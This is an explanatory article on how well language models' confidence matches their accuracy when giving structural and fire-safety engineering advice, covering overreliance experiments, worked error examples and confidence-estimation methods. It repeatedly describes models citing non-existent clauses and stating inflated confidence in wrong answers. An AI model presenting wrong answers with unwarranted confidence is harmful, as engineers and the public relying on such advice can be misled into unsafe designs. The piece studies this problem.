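# Calibration of language models in safety-critical engineering advice

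## What confidence means in an engineering recommendation

Calibration in a language model is the agreement between how confident the model is in its answers and how often those answers are right. It matters most when someone is about to act on an answer. A structural engineer converting an office floor into a records archive might ask a chatbot what load the floor must carry. The chatbot replies with a figure in kilonewtons per square metre, a clause number and two sentences of reasoning. The figure may be right, or it may be for an ordinary office, from another country's annex, or from no code at all. The reply would read about the same in all four cases, and the engineer has to decide whether to glance at the code, spend the afternoon on it, or carry on with the design.

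*Calculation models*, guidance from the Institution of Structural Engineers, a British professional body, advises engineers to treat a language model as an inexperienced junior. But a sensible junior asks when unsure, whereas the guidance describes models as "overly confident and unlikely to ask for help". It therefore tells engineers to keep the design code on hand and look up every equation, because models often produce equations that do not exist. This advice is sound, but it treats every answer alike. A well-calibrated confidence figure would let engineers check most carefully the answers most likely to be wrong.

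### Language models and safety-critical advice

A large language model is a program that has learned from an enormous body of text to continue a piece of text. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) describes how developers build one. In pre-training, they run billions or trillions of examples through a network of simple processing units, and an algorithm adjusts the connections between the units when the network makes mistakes. Post-training then rewards outputs that people prefer or that pass some check, such as a verified answer to a maths problem. The finished model writes its reply in fragments, each a likely continuation of the text before it. It produces clause numbers the same way, so it can cite a clause that doesn't exist. According to the same report, leading systems now match or beat experts on many professional examinations but still sometimes give false information.

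How well an answer is written is a poor guide to whether it is correct. In *Towards a Benchmark for Fire Safety Code Interpretation* (Qiu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026), architects and fire engineers practising in Hong Kong rated answers to open questions about the city's fire safety code without being told which model had written each one. Claude Opus 4.5 scored 79 out of 100 for clarity and 66 for accuracy. The size of the gap depends partly on the marking scheme, which set a fixed penalty for each kind of fault (a fabricated clause earned 30 for accuracy, and a gap in the reasoning earned 50 for clarity). But all five systems the experts rated scored higher for clarity than for accuracy.

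An engineering recommendation here is any answer that tells someone what to build, assume or do. It may be a design value, such as the archive load, a reading of a code clause, a hazard rating for the area around a solvent tank, or an operating action, such as restarting a pump now or waiting. The Institution of Structural Engineers' *Implementing AI in structural engineering* lists finding codes, designing structural elements and assessing existing structures among engineers' current uses of AI. The American Society of Civil Engineers (ASCE, 2026) also describes design and construction firms increasingly using AI tools in work where a mistake can be catastrophic.

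A recommendation is safety-critical if acting on a wrong version of it could injure people, however easy the question is. Any fire engineer could answer one of the Hong Kong questions, for example, but a wrong answer could kill people. The question concerns a restaurant for about 80 patrons whose main exit door swings inward to keep the pavement clear. According to the reference answer, this is unacceptable. The door of a room used by more than 30 people must open in the direction of escape, because a crowd pressing against an inward-opening door can trap itself.

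### Accuracy, confidence and ranking ability

Accuracy is the share of answers that are correct. Confidence is the probability that an answer is correct, either as the model states it or as someone computes it from the model's behaviour, and these two figures can disagree. A model is calibrated when its confidence matches its accuracy, so that, for example, 75% of the answers it gives with 75% confidence are correct (Steyvers and Peters, 2025, *Metacognition and Uncertainty Communication in Humans and Large Language Models*). A model is overconfident when its confidence is higher than its accuracy, and underconfident when it is lower.

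Michael, BenShushan and colleagues (2026), in *Confidence Calibration in Large Language Models*, compared stated confidence with accuracy in eleven models from 2024 and 2025. Across tests of trivia, logic, reading and life expectancy, the models stated 88% confidence on average and were right 79% of the time, a gap of nine points. Those models are already old, so the more durable finding is that the average hid errors in both directions: the models were mostly underconfident on easy science questions and overconfident on hard logic puzzles. Such errors could also cancel out to an average gap near zero.

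A model's confidence can help an engineer decide which answers to distrust only if it tends to be higher for right answers than for wrong ones. This is called ranking ability, or metacognitive sensitivity in psychology. One measure of it is the probability that a randomly chosen right answer has higher confidence than a randomly chosen wrong one. A model with no ranking ability scores 50%, the same as chance.

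Suppose two models answer the same 100 questions and each gets 90 right. The first gives 97.5% confidence to 80 of its answers, of which 78 are right, and 60% to the other 20, of which 12 are right. Eight of its ten errors are therefore among the 20 answers it was less confident about. The second model gives 90% confidence to every answer.

The two models are equally accurate. Suppose the engineer has time to check 20 answers properly, and that a proper check catches any error. With the varied model, she checks the 20 low-confidence answers, finds eight errors and misses two. The flat model's confidence scores don't help her choose which answers to check, so she picks 20 at random and, on average, finds two errors and misses eight.

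The flat model is still perfectly calibrated, because its confidence is always 90% and 90% of its answers are right. If its confidence were always 99%, it would be overconfident by nine points and just as useless for sorting right answers from wrong ones. Confidence can also sort answers perfectly but be badly calibrated. Servajean and Servajean (2026), in *Measuring (some aspects of) the metacognition of AI*, imagine a respondent who gives 100% to every right answer and 99% to every wrong one. These numbers are badly misleading, since anyone who reads "99%" will assume the answer is safe.

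| Confidence pattern (90 of 100 right in every case) | Calibrated? | Ranking ability | Errors left after checking the 20 least confident answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| 97.5% on 80 answers, 60% on 20 | Yes | Good | 2 |
| 90% on every answer | Yes | None | 8 on average |
| 99% on every answer | No, overconfident | None | 8 on average |
| 100% on right answers, 99% on wrong ones | No, overconfident | Perfect | 0 |

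In *Calibration as a First-Class Criterion in LLM Evaluation*, Sanz-Guerrero and von der Wense (2026) make a similar comparison between two models that are right 90% of the time, and they credit calibration with the difference. This is slightly wrong, because by their own definition a model that always gives 70% confidence and is right 70% of the time is perfectly calibrated, yet its figures don't show which answers to check. That depends on how well a model's confidence ranks right answers above wrong ones. Calibration helps the engineer decide when to stop checking. If the varied model's figures are calibrated, she can expect about two errors among the 80 answers she has not checked, and can consider whether the project can tolerate that many.

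Real models show both defects. *Uncertainty Decomposition for Clarification Seeking in LLM Agents* (2026) found that AI agents' confidence scores helped to rank their actions but were consistently higher than their success rates, so the scores need correcting before anyone reads them as probabilities. Something close to the flat model appears in product recommendation. *Do LLM Recommenders Know When They're Hallucinating?* (2026) reports average stated confidence between 67 and 86 out of 100 in every condition tested, while the share of recommended items that existed varied enormously between catalogues. Each model's confidence stayed near its usual level, and whether it was overconfident or underconfident depended mostly on the catalogue. Product recommendation is very different from structural design, but *Evaluating Hydro-Science and Engineering Knowledge of Large Language Models* (Hu,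 Shan and colleagues, 2025) also found that two models gave the top confidence score to most of their answers on hydraulic engineering.

### Why calibration cannot certify one answer

If a well-calibrated chatbot gives an engineer a load for an archive with a stated confidence of 90%, about nine in ten answers of this kind are right. Calibration is a property of a group of answers, so however well calibrated the chatbot is, the engineer still doesn't know whether this particular load is right until it is verified.

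The meaning of a 90% confidence depends on which questions count as "of this kind". Suppose that 80 of the flat model's 100 questions were on textbook mechanics and 20 were on national annexes, the documents in which each country sets its own values for a shared code. The model might get 78 of the mechanics questions and 12 of the annex questions right. Its 90% confidence would then match its accuracy across all 100 questions, but an engineer who asked only about annexes would get right answers 60% of the time. A calibration result is therefore reliable only for a similar mix of questions, and engineers in one office tend to ask a narrow mix.

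Calibration also gives every error the same weight, whether it concerns a paint thickness or a floor load. A model can therefore be calibrated across a hundred answers and still make its few confident errors on questions where a mistake could injure people. Even at a calibrated 99% confidence, about ten of every 1,000 answers will be wrong, and they will look the same as the correct ones.

### Missing knowledge and an uncertain world

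When a model gives 60% confidence, the remaining 40% may reflect a missing fact that someone could look up, such as which country's annex applies, or something no one can know in advance, such as the height of the worst flood in the next century.

Engineers had names for two kinds of uncertainty long before language models. Der Kiureghian and Ditlevsen (2009), in *Aleatory or epistemic?*, call uncertainty epistemic if the person building the model sees a way to reduce it with more data or a better model, and aleatory if they don't. The two usually occur together. Li, Valdebenito and colleagues (2026), in *Aleatory and epistemic uncertainty in reliability analysis*, use wind on a building as their example. The wind itself varies, and more data won't change that. But engineers use limited records to estimate how much it varies, and longer records would improve the estimate.

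Engineers need to distinguish natural variation from lack of knowledge because either can change the probability of failure. Suppose a part's strength averages 50 units with a standard deviation of 10, and its load averages 20 with a standard deviation of 4. If both are normally distributed, the load exceeds the strength with a probability of about 0.0027, or one in 375. That figure assumes the averages are known. If the true average strength were 45, the probability would be about one in 100. It would be nearly four times as high because the analyst had the wrong average, even though the scatter was the same.

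Users can often reduce the uncertainty in a language model's advice that comes from missing knowledge, but not the uncertainty that comes from chance events such as floods. Qiu and colleagues asked their models 400 multiple-choice questions twice, once naming the Hong Kong code and once giving no jurisdiction. Naming the code raised Claude Opus 4.5's score from 81% to 86% and Grok-4's from 84% to 90%. Qwen Plus did two points worse, but most models made fewer errors with that single sentence of context.

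Sanz-Guerrero and von der Wense class the uncertainty in an under-specified question as aleatoric, because more training would not help the model guess what the user left out, and they recommend that the model abstain. But when an engineer leaves out the jurisdiction, the uncertainty is clearly epistemic from her point of view, because she knows what country she is in. It seems better to classify uncertainty by what would resolve it. If a document or a question to the user would resolve it, the uncertainty is epistemic, whether the model or the user lacks the information.

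Confusing a model's confidence in its answer with the probability of the event it describes leads to the wrong fix. Suppose an engineer asks for the level of the 100-year flood at a site, which the river has a 1% chance of exceeding in any year. The answer may be in a published flood map, and the model's confidence is about whether it has given that level correctly. The model could be 95% confident, and right, while the river still has about a 40% chance of exceeding that level at least once in the next 50 years. That risk is part of a correct answer. If the model is only 60% confident because it may have the wrong river, the engineer should check the map rather than raise the flood wall.

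### Why a safety factor does not cover a wrong answer

Design codes contain margins for uncertainty, but these should not be assumed to cover a chatbot's mistakes. A designer working to the Eurocodes, the European design codes for structures, multiplies expected loads by one partial factor and divides material strengths by another, so that ordinary variation in either does not make the building collapse. The JRC, the European Commission's research centre, describes partial factors as a way to deal with uncertainties in design. The Eurocodes' target failure probability for ordinary buildings is roughly 7 in 100,000 over fifty years.

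Real structural failures depend mainly on human error, which calculated failure probabilities leave out. Structural engineers therefore have a calibration problem too. *Interpretation of probability in structural safety* (2025) discusses how closely we should expect calculated reliability to match observed failures.

Suppose the right load for the archive is 7.5 kilonewtons per square metre and the chatbot gave 2.5, a typical figure for an office. The engineer applies the code's load factor of 1.5 and designs for 3.75, which is half the unfactored load the shelves may put on the floor. The other margins in the design would have to make up the difference, and nobody sized them for that. The load factor allows for scatter around the right load, so it can't correct for a load that belongs to a different kind of room.

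Thorburn and MacArthur warned of this in 1993, as the European codes were being introduced. They thought too much emphasis on partial factors disguises the real risk, because adjusting the factors affects economy and serviceability, while gross error in design or construction is the greatest danger to the public. An answer taken from the wrong clause is a gross error of this kind, whether it comes from a graduate or a language model. The engineer also cannot convert a stated confidence into a safety margin. If she adds 10% to the load in response to 90% confidence, she covers almost none of the risk, because the 10% of answers expected to be wrong include some that are wrong by a factor of three.

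## How a confident error reaches a design or an operating decision

The margins in a design code don't cover a load taken from the wrong clause, so someone has to catch the mistake before the building depends on it. The archive floor example shows how easily everyone can miss it.

Suppose a chatbot gives an engineer a floor load of 2.5 kilonewtons per square metre when the correct figure is 7.5. People read an unhedged statement as confident, according to *Measuring and mitigating overreliance to build human-compatible AI* (2025), and human raters often prefer confident-sounding answers whether or not they are right. The engineer has used 2.5 on dozens of office floors, so the number looks familiar. She has two other deadlines that week, and she reads the clause number in the answer without opening the code to check it.

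She then types the load into a spreadsheet, with no record of where it came from. The existing floor can carry an office load, so the calculation shows that it needs no strengthening. The column and foundation checks use the same cell. A colleague goes through the arithmetic and correctly finds no errors. These checks make the floor look well checked, although nobody has compared the load with the building code.

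The archive opens with empty shelves. If it fills by 5% of capacity each year, the load will reach 3.75 kilonewtons per square metre after ten years, the value the engineer designed for after applying the load factor. Until then the floor may show no sign of trouble. At the start, the engineer could have corrected the load in a few minutes by checking the building code. If someone notices the error ten years later, before the floor fails, the owner will have to empty the building and strengthen the floor.

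Errors from ordinary software have already reached engineering designs. CROSS (Collaborative Reporting for Safer Structures), a scheme through which engineers voluntarily report safety concerns, describes one case in *Unconservative design of flat slab due to software modelling issues* (2024), where a modelling problem ended with a contractor building an under-designed concrete slab. A single such mistake can make a steel structure collapse, according to *Uncertainties and human errors in the design and execution of steel structures* (2017).

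Official approval doesn't always stop a questionable design either. In November 2026 a three-storey apartment building in Brooklyn collapsed beside an excavation, killing eight people and injuring 18. Brand (2026) reported in *Engineers question city-approved plans after Brooklyn building collapse* that the city had approved plans requiring steel braces for every other building around the site but no extra bracing for that one. Three structural engineers who read the plans afterwards were surprised that the city had accepted them. Brand's account mentions no AI and does not establish the cause, and the developers had also ignored a stop-work order earlier in the year.

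An error can reach an operating decision by a much shorter path. Suppose a plant operator asks a chatbot how long to ventilate a solvent tank before maintenance, and it gives too short a time. If he acts on it immediately, someone could be hurt within the hour, with no calculation or second engineer in between. If he copies the time into a written procedure, every shift will repeat the error. Each job without an accident will then look like evidence that the time is safe, even though vapour left in the tank could still ignite if there is a spark.

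Thomas and Wagner (2026), in *Culture Clashes*, classify uses of language models in safety-critical engineering by how much the model does on its own, how much depends on the result, and how easily people can observe what it produced. Although the model only answered a question, the ventilation time is dangerous because much depends on it and people cannot easily observe what the model produced.

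### Rare loads and repeated errors

A programmer who copies faulty code from a chatbot often finds out within minutes because the program doesn't run, but a structure can stand for decades without meeting the load that would expose a mistake. Suppose an error leaves a roof unable to survive a storm that has a 2% chance of occurring in any year. The chance that no such storm arrives in the first ten years is about 82% (0.98^10), so the error will probably stay hidden while the designers are still paying attention to the roof. But the chance of at least one such storm over a 50-year life is about 64%.

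Flaws can stay hidden for decades. The condominium tower in Surfside, Florida, had stood for about forty years when it collapsed in 2021. A federal investigation attributed the collapse to flaws in its design and construction, according to Engineering News-Record's *NIST Report Details How Design, Construction Flaws Led to Surfside Condo Collapse*.

Such delays also make it hard for engineers to learn from their mistakes. Prevatt (2026), in *AI Use in Structural Engineering Practice, and the Preservation of Engineering Judgment*, gives the example of houses in tornado country. After a tornado struck Lubbock, Texas, in 1970, researchers identified practical ways to make low-rise houses withstand extreme wind. Model building codes and ordinary practice still haven't systematically adopted them, and storms keep causing the same damage. Prevatt argues that this happens because researchers see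 damage accumulate over decades, while practising engineers usually work on one project at a time.

The same problem affects an engineer's trust in a chatbot. If she has used a hundred of its answers without trouble, she has learned something about the answers that daily use tests, but almost nothing about those that only a severe storm would test.

A language model can also repeat one error across many projects. Suppose 200 offices need the same design value. If 200 engineers each look it up and each has an independent 5% chance of getting it wrong, there will be about ten wrong designs, and very rarely more than 20. If all 200 instead ask the same model, which has a 5% chance of having the value wrong and gives everyone the same answer, the expected number of wrong designs is still ten, but the actual number will be either zero or 200. Real models vary their answers with the wording of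 the question and from one run to the next, so the repetition would be less complete. The risk of many wrong designs at once is still far greater than with independent engineers.

Repeating an error across many designs might reveal it sooner. If 40 roofs at widely separated sites share the weakness described above, there is a better than even chance that a severe enough storm will hit at least one of them in the first year. But by then the other 39 will also have been built, and someone will have to identify them.

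Engineers know this problem from conventional software. CROSS's *Incorrect steel section properties in structural analysis software* (2026) describes a program whose database held wrong data for a steel section, so any user who selected that section would get the same wrong properties. With language models, the shared source can be harder to spot. The Institution of Structural Engineers points out that many firms' in-house tools are wrappers around the same few commercial models, so a designer and a checker may use differently branded tools that are prone to the same errors.

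### Documented cases

As of early December 2026, there appears to be no published case of investigators tracing a collapse, explosion or other physical failure to a language model's advice. The nearest engineering case involves AI use after the failure. In 2020 an explosion at Watson Grinding, a factory in Houston, killed three people and destroyed about 200 homes. Federal investigators blamed a degraded and badly crimped hose that leaked flammable gas. Homeowners sued the manufacturer 3M, alleging among other things that the company had not properly serviced the factory's gas detection system.

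Koebler (2026), in *Show How 3M Is 0% at Fault*, reported that an expert witness hired by 3M had used ChatGPT to write significant parts of his report. The plaintiffs claim that ChatGPT produced more than 80% of it, according to CBS News' *Use of AI backfires on an expert witness at trial*. The witness had told ChatGPT what conclusion to reach, and Koebler's title quotes that instruction. The result was a firm technical conclusion with little indication of how strong the evidence was. A model that is too sure of a design value can produce a similar result, though the fault is different.

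In a case outside engineering, Fortune (2025) reported that a Deloitte study for a Canadian province's health department based conclusions about cost-effectiveness on academic papers that did not exist. Deloitte Canada said it was correcting a small number of citations and stood by its recommendations.

The lack of a traced physical failure is only weak evidence that AI advice has been harmless so far. Engineers have used these tools for a few years, and the archive floor would take ten to become overloaded. Investigators may also never learn that a number came from a chatbot. IStructE's *What we're learning from CROSS*, a review of twenty years and more than 1,000 published safety reports, includes communication failures, gaps in competency and poor checking among its recurring themes. An investigator who found the archive's wrong load could reasonably attribute it to poor checking and look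 no further. In the 3M case, the prompts came out because of a lawsuit. The industry does expect trouble. ACEC Research Institute's *Leading Through AI Risk* (2026), a study for American engineering firms, lists the technical reliability of AI output first among eight areas of risk.

### How people respond to a confident answer

The archive error would have been easiest to stop when the engineer was deciding how closely to check. Psychologists have run several experiments on that decision, mostly with members of the public rather than engineers.

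In *What Large Language Models Know and What People Think They Know*, Steyvers, Tejeda and colleagues (2024) compared how well models and their readers can tell right answers from wrong ones. They showed 301 people 40 questions each, with a model's answer to every question, and asked them to estimate the probability that each answer was correct. Participants could not see the model's own confidence, which the researchers calculated from the probabilities the model assigned to possible answers. The models, GPT-3.5, PaLM 2 and a small version of GPT-4o, are now old.

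When the models explained their answers in their usual style, participants were little better than chance at telling good answers from bad. Their ranking ability was 59% to 60%, compared with 75% to 78% for the models' internal confidence. That confidence therefore contained useful information about which answers were doubtful, but most of it did not reach the participants.

Steyvers and colleagues then had the models begin their answers with phrases such as "I am sure" or "I am not sure", and varied the length of the explanations. Participants' confidence closely followed the wording. Longer explanations also made participants more confident, but no better at spotting errors. The two sentences of reasoning under the archive load may have reassured the engineer in the same way, without giving her better grounds for trusting it.

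When the researchers selected only the responses whose wording matched the model's actual confidence, participants' estimates became better calibrated and separated right answers from wrong ones better. Their own answers to the multiple-choice questions didn't improve, however, because they lacked the knowledge to replace a doubtful answer with a good one. When they overrode the model, they were right 33% of the time, while the model's answers to those questions were right 39% of the time. An engineer can consult the design code, so a warning should help her more than it helped the participants.

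Small differences in phrasing can greatly change how often people rely on an answer. In *Relying on the Unreliable* (2024), people relied on an answer 4% of the time when it began "I'm not sure, maybe it's" and 96% of the time when it began "I am certain it's". The figure was 52% for "I'm pretty sure" and 84% for "I'm pretty confident", though few engineers would say there is much difference between the two. Sanz-Guerrero and von der Wense cite this research, including a 2024 study by Kim and colleagues, to support the claim that people tend to act on wrong answers that sound confident and double-check right ones that sound hesitant.

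Access to a model can also stop people from admitting that they don't know. In *AI advice suppresses people's willingness to say "I don't know"*, Marcoccia, Quattrociocchi and Capraro (2026) report five experiments in which they asked 3,132 people six hard questions about visual details in films, such as the colour of a team's uniform. Participants could decline to answer, and some had access to advice from a language model that got these questions wrong almost every time.

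In one of the experiments, people declined to answer 44% of the time without the model and 3% of the time with access to it. Marcoccia and colleagues scored correctness in three other experiments. Among participants with no money at stake, those without the model got 27.5% of the questions right and those with it got 9.2%. In the one experiment that asked about confidence, the average was 30 out of 100 without the model and 76 with it. Since people with the model got fewer questions right, some of them must have dropped an answer that would have been correct.

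Financial incentives helped a little. In one experiment, the researchers paid participants ten cents for each right answer, deducted ten cents for each wrong one and reminded them of this at every question. People with access to the model then declined to answer 8% of the time, up from 2% without the incentives, but people without the model declined 41% of the time under the same rules. The effect was just as strong when the advice appeared automatically, as it does in many search engines.

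These experiments deliberately used a model that was wrong almost every time. An engineer would be foolish to ignore a model that is right nine times in ten, and Marcoccia and colleagues didn't test whether people stop saying "I don't know" to the same degree when the advice is usually good. An engineer also knows her subject and has far more than ten cents to lose. The effect may therefore differ in size in engineering, but its direction is probably the same, since a long run of good answers gives her more reason to accept the next one.

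Showing people a model's uncertainty does not automatically fix this. *Not All Uncertainty Is Equal* (2026) compared ways of displaying it. Marking uncertainty on individual words or fragments made people agree with the AI more often but did not help them detect its errors. Marking the uncertainty of the relations in an answer made people click fewer links and run fewer web searches. They seem to have treated the marks as a substitute for checking. In an engineering office, an engineer might not consult the code because nothing in the answer is highlighted.

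### How many errors escape

The effect of a model's inflated confidence on safety depends on how an office uses that confidence. Suppose an office takes 1,000 recommendations from a model and 100 of them are wrong. Engineers use the model's confidence to decide whether each recommendation gets a full check, which catches 90% of errors, or a light check, which catches 30%. An escaped error is a wrong recommendation that passes its check and that someone then acts on.

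If the model's confidence is low on most of its errors, 80 out of 100 errors might get full checks and the other 20 light ones. The full checks miss 8 and the light checks miss 14, so 22 errors escape. If its confidence is inflated, only 10 of the 100 might get full checks. The full checks miss 1 and the light checks miss 63 of the other 90, so 64 errors escape. Nearly three times as many errors escape in the second case, even though the model is equally accurate and the engineers are equally careful in both.

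The safer case takes more review time, because a model that flags most of its errors will also flag some right answers. Suppose it sends 250 recommendations to full checks, 80 wrong and 170 right, while the model with inflated confidence sends only 30. If a full check takes two hours and a light one ten minutes, the office spends 625 hours on review in the first case and about 222 in the second. The difference is just under ten hours for each additional error caught, which is time worth spending if the error is an overloaded floor.

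The extra hours alone would not have achieved this. If the office chose 250 recommendations at random for full checks, they would include about 25 of the errors, and 55 would go undetected.

| How the office chooses answers for full checks | Full checks | Review hours | Errors that escape |
|---|---|---|---|
| Confidence that is low on most errors | 250 | 625 | 22 |
| Inflated confidence | 30 | 222 | 64 |
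| At random | 250 | 625 | 55 |

The catch rates are invented, and real ones would vary with the task. The example also assumes that engineers follow the rule. The experiments suggest that a confident answer can make people check less carefully, so the light checks might catch fewer than 30% of the errors in such answers, and more than 64 would escape.

### The cost of underconfidence

Frequent hedging can reduce the number of errors that escape review, but it adds many hours of checking. Suppose the same model hedges on 800 of its 1,000 recommendations, including 98 of the 100 wrong ones. If the office fully checks all 800, only about 11 errors escape, but the review takes more than 1,600 hours. Compared with the 625-hour review, that is over 90 extra hours for each additional error caught.

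Few offices could spend that much time. If this one has 625 hours, it can fully check only 250 of the 800. If the model hedged on all 800 in the same words, the engineers can't tell which to check first, and they miss about 52 errors. This is more than twice as many as with the model that flagged 250, and almost as bad as choosing at random. Engineers would also soon learn that the warning usually means nothing. Sanz-Guerrero and von der Wense write that a model that hedges on every response "provides no useful signal".

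Underconfidence can also cause harm directly, when someone ignores correct advice. Suppose the owner of the Hong Kong restaurant asks a chatbot about the inward-opening door, and it replies that it isn't sure, but maybe the door should open outwards. Hardly anyone in the phrasing experiment relied on answers that began this way, so the owner may well leave the door as it is.

When people reject correct advice from an AI, researchers call it underreliance. *The Decision to Verify* (2026) describes it as understudied and potentially as harmful as accepting wrong advice, and Thomas and Wagner count unwarranted rejection among the risks in safety-critical engineering. Underreliance depends on the person as well as on how the advice is worded. *Beyond the Steeper Curve* (2026) cites an experiment with 249 people in which those who overestimated their own competence tended to discount AI recommendations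 they should have accepted. An experienced engineer who is too sure of her memory of the code could make the same mistake.

The same model can be underconfident on easy questions and overconfident on hard ones, as were the models that Michael and colleagues tested. An office that used such a model's confidence to decide which answers to check fully would check too many answers to easy questions and too few to hard ones, where most of the errors are.

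## Where a model's confidence figure comes from

An office that sorts answers by confidence needs a number for each one. Several methods can produce that number, and their results for the same answer can differ widely.

For example, a beam might span 6 m between simple supports, which leave its ends free to rotate, and carry 10 kN per metre. Its largest bending moment, which determines how strong it must be, is wL²/8, where w is the load per metre and L is the span. That gives 10 × 6² / 8 = 45 kNm. An engineer can confirm this in two lines, because each support carries half of the 60 kN total, so the moment at midspan is 30 × 3 from the support minus 30 × 1.5 from the load on that half, which is 45 kNm.

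Suppose she asks a model instead, and it answers 30 kNm using wL²/12, the formula for a beam with both ends built rigidly into walls. She asks ten times and gets 30 kNm nine times and 45 kNm once. If she designs for 30 kNm with a load factor of 1.5, the beam can resist 45 kNm. The unfactored load already produces 45 kNm, so the error uses up the whole load factor.

### Token probabilities

At each step, a model computes a probability for every fragment of text, or token, that could come next. Multiplying the probabilities of the tokens it wrote gives the probability of the whole answer:

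p(y | x) = p(y₁ | x) × p(y₂ | x, y₁) × … × p(y_T | x, y₁, …, y_T₋₁)

Here x is the question and y is an answer of T tokens. The calculation takes almost no extra compute because the model has already produced the numbers. An ordinary chat window doesn't show them, however.

Multiplying token probabilities gives longer answers lower scores, even if the extra words add nothing. Twelve tokens at 95% each give 54%, while 24 give 29%. The usual correction, length normalisation, takes the T-th root of the product, p(y | x)^(1/T), where T is the number of tokens. This brings both answers back to 95%. Lin, Lan and colleagues (2026) note in *Uncertainty Quantification for LLM Agents* that length normalisation reduces the effect of length but does not remove it.

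Normalising for length can also hide serious uncertainty. Suppose a model writes a 20-token reply using one of the two beam formulas, and gives the divisors 8 and 12 a probability of 50% each. The other 19 tokens each have a probability of 99%. The product of the token probabilities is 41%, but the normalised score is 96%.

Once the model has written wL²/12, the "30" is just arithmetic and its probability will be close to 100%, so the tokens of the final answer alone don't show whether the model was unsure of the divisor. *Reported Confidence in LLMs Tracks Commitment More Than Correctness* (2026) describes this problem in models that reason before they answer, attributes it to uncertainty being spread along the reasoning, and finds no agreed way to read that uncertainty from token probabilities. Even someone who knew to look at the divisor would not be alarmed in the beam example, since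 a model that picks 12 nine times in ten gives it a probability of roughly 90%.

### Stated confidence

The simplest method is to ask the model how sure it is. It works with any chatbot, uses a few extra tokens and gives a percentage or a phrase such as "fairly confident".

A model produces its confidence figure the same way it produces the rest of its text. Lin and colleagues point out that stated confidence can match accuracy over many answers without reflecting how the model reached any particular one. The figures also tend to be high, partly because of how developers train models. They tend to be round numbers too. In the life-expectancy test by Michael and colleagues, four of the six chat models gave round numbers every time.

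An engineer with access to token probabilities can get a finer figure. *On the Pitfalls of Verbalized Confidence Priors for Calibrating Large Reasoning Models* (2026) describes a method that stops the model just after it writes "0." and reads the probability P(d) of each digit d from 0 to 9. The confidence is the sum of P(d) × (d/10 + 0.05). If the model gives 70% to the digit 9, 20% to 8 and 10% to 5, the result is 89%. Another method, P(True), shows the model its own answer and reads the probability that it will call the answer true.

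The meaning of a confidence figure also depends on when the model states it. *CALIBER* (2026) explains that a figure given before any reasoning estimates the chance that the model will solve the question, while one given afterwards estimates whether this particular answer is right. For the beam, the correct figure beforehand is 10%. Afterwards it should be near zero if the answer is 30 kNm and near 100% if it is 45 kNm. In *On Calibration of Large Language Models*, Yang, Wu and colleagues (2026) argue that the first figure is the useful one for deciding how much computing to use on each question. An engineer assessing a single answer needs the second figure.

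The model's stated confidence is probably not a reliable guide to whether its answer for the beam is correct. *Reported Confidence in LLMs* found that stated confidence follows a model's commitment to an answer more closely than the answer's correctness, and this model commits to 30 kNm nine times in ten. Token probabilities may be no better. Studies comparing them with stated confidence have reached opposite conclusions, and *Same Answer, Different Confidence* (2026) shows that which one performs better can depend on the method of measurement, even when the answers stay the same. An office would have to compare the two on its own questions.

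### Agreement among repeated samples

Another approach is to ask the same question several times and use the share of replies that give the most common answer as the confidence figure. This requires only the model's text output, but ten samples take ten times as much computation as one.

For the beam, the result is 90% confidence in 30 kNm, although the model is right only 10% of the time. Ten samples also give an imprecise estimate, since nine matching answers out of ten are consistent with a true rate of agreement anywhere from about 56% to nearly 100%. Agreement also depends on how much randomness the user allows. At the lowest setting, the model will give much the same answer every time, whether or not it is right.

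In *The Consistency Hypothesis in Uncertainty Quantification for Large Language Models*, Xiao, Bhattacharjya and colleagues (2025) spelled out the assumption behind this method, that a correct answer resembles the other samples more than an incorrect one does. They tested several versions of it on eight datasets covering question answering, summarising and database queries, and found that it often held. It fails for the beam, where the correct answer is the one that differs from the rest. DNV's *A Practical Guide to Uncertainty Estimation Methods for Large Language Models*, written for industries such as shipping and energy, also warns that sampling mainly measures how consistently a model responds, rather than whether its knowledge is reliable.

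Simple counting also breaks down when answers are sentences, because "45 kNm at midspan" and "the peak moment is 45 kNm" look different. Farquhar, Kossen and colleagues (2024), in *Detecting hallucinations in large language models using semantic entropy*, dealt with this by grouping answers by meaning. Two answers go in the same group if each implies the other. The spread across groups is then

H = −Σ pᵢ ln pᵢ

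where pᵢ is the share of samples in group i. (A fuller version weights the samples by their token probabilities.) H is zero when all the samples agree and 2.30 when ten samples give ten different answers. The beam's nine-to-one split gives 0.33, so semantic entropy would pass the unsafe answer too.

Grouping answers takes judgement. In one of Farquhar and colleagues' examples, the method put "1998" and "1 October 1998" in separate groups and so reported uncertainty where there was none. In engineering, it might likewise separate 45 kNm from 67.5 kNm, although the second figure is only the first multiplied by a load factor of 1.5.

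Semantic entropy worked better than the alternatives tested on the models of the time. Its ranking ability averaged 79% over 30 combinations of model and task, against 69% for entropy without grouping and 70% for P(True). But Farquhar and colleagues say it doesn't help when a model is systematically wrong.

*Too Consistent to Detect* (Tan, Sun and colleagues, 2025) measured the size of that blind spot using errors where a model's default answer and 15 random samples all meant the same wrong thing, a slightly stricter condition than the beam's nine in ten. The ranking ability of semantic entropy was 36% to 54% on these errors, which is about chance or worse, compared with 82% to 92% on errors that varied between samples. On the repeated errors, P(True) scored 53% to 75% and token probability 46% to 63%.

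The four models in that comparison were small and date from 2024. Tan and colleagues' study of different model sizes raises a more lasting concern. Larger models made far fewer errors that varied between samples, but about as many repeated errors as smaller ones, or slightly more. If this still holds, agreement between samples will become less useful as models improve, because a larger share of the remaining errors will be repeated ones, which it misses.

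### Classifiers trained on internal activations

While a model processes an answer, its layers produce long lists of numbers called activations. Researchers can collect answers they know to be right or wrong and train a small classifier, or probe, to distinguish the right answers from the wrong ones using only the activations. Once trained, the probe adds almost no computation to each answer.

Probes did best among the single-model methods Tan and colleagues tested, with a ranking ability of 75% to 86% on repeated errors. This fell to 69% to 79% when the training questions came from a different dataset. So a probe might well catch the wrong beam formula, especially if its training data included many structural calculations with checked answers. Few offices have such a collection, and offices can't read the activations of a closed commercial model.

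What a probe is trained to predict also matters. Some researchers train probes to predict semantic entropy without the repeated sampling. This reduces computation, but such a probe would presumably also fail to flag the beam error.

### Five hundred runs per beam

Liu, Geng and colleagues (2025), in *A Large Language Model-Empowered Agent for Reliable and Robust Structural Analysis*, tested a model's consistency on beam problems. They gave Llama-3.3 70B, an open model from late 2024, eight problems, each with a 10 m beam, and asked for the forces at the supports, which are easier to find than moments. Four of the beams were simply supported, and the other four had a support at midspan, so that half the beam hung free. They moved the load along each beam in 1 m steps and ran the model 500 times at every position.

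On the simply supported beams, the model was right 94% of the time for a short distributed load and 87% for a single point load. With both a point load and a distributed load, it was right between 73% and 76% of the time. When the load was on the overhanging half, accuracy fell much further, to below 10% in the worst case.

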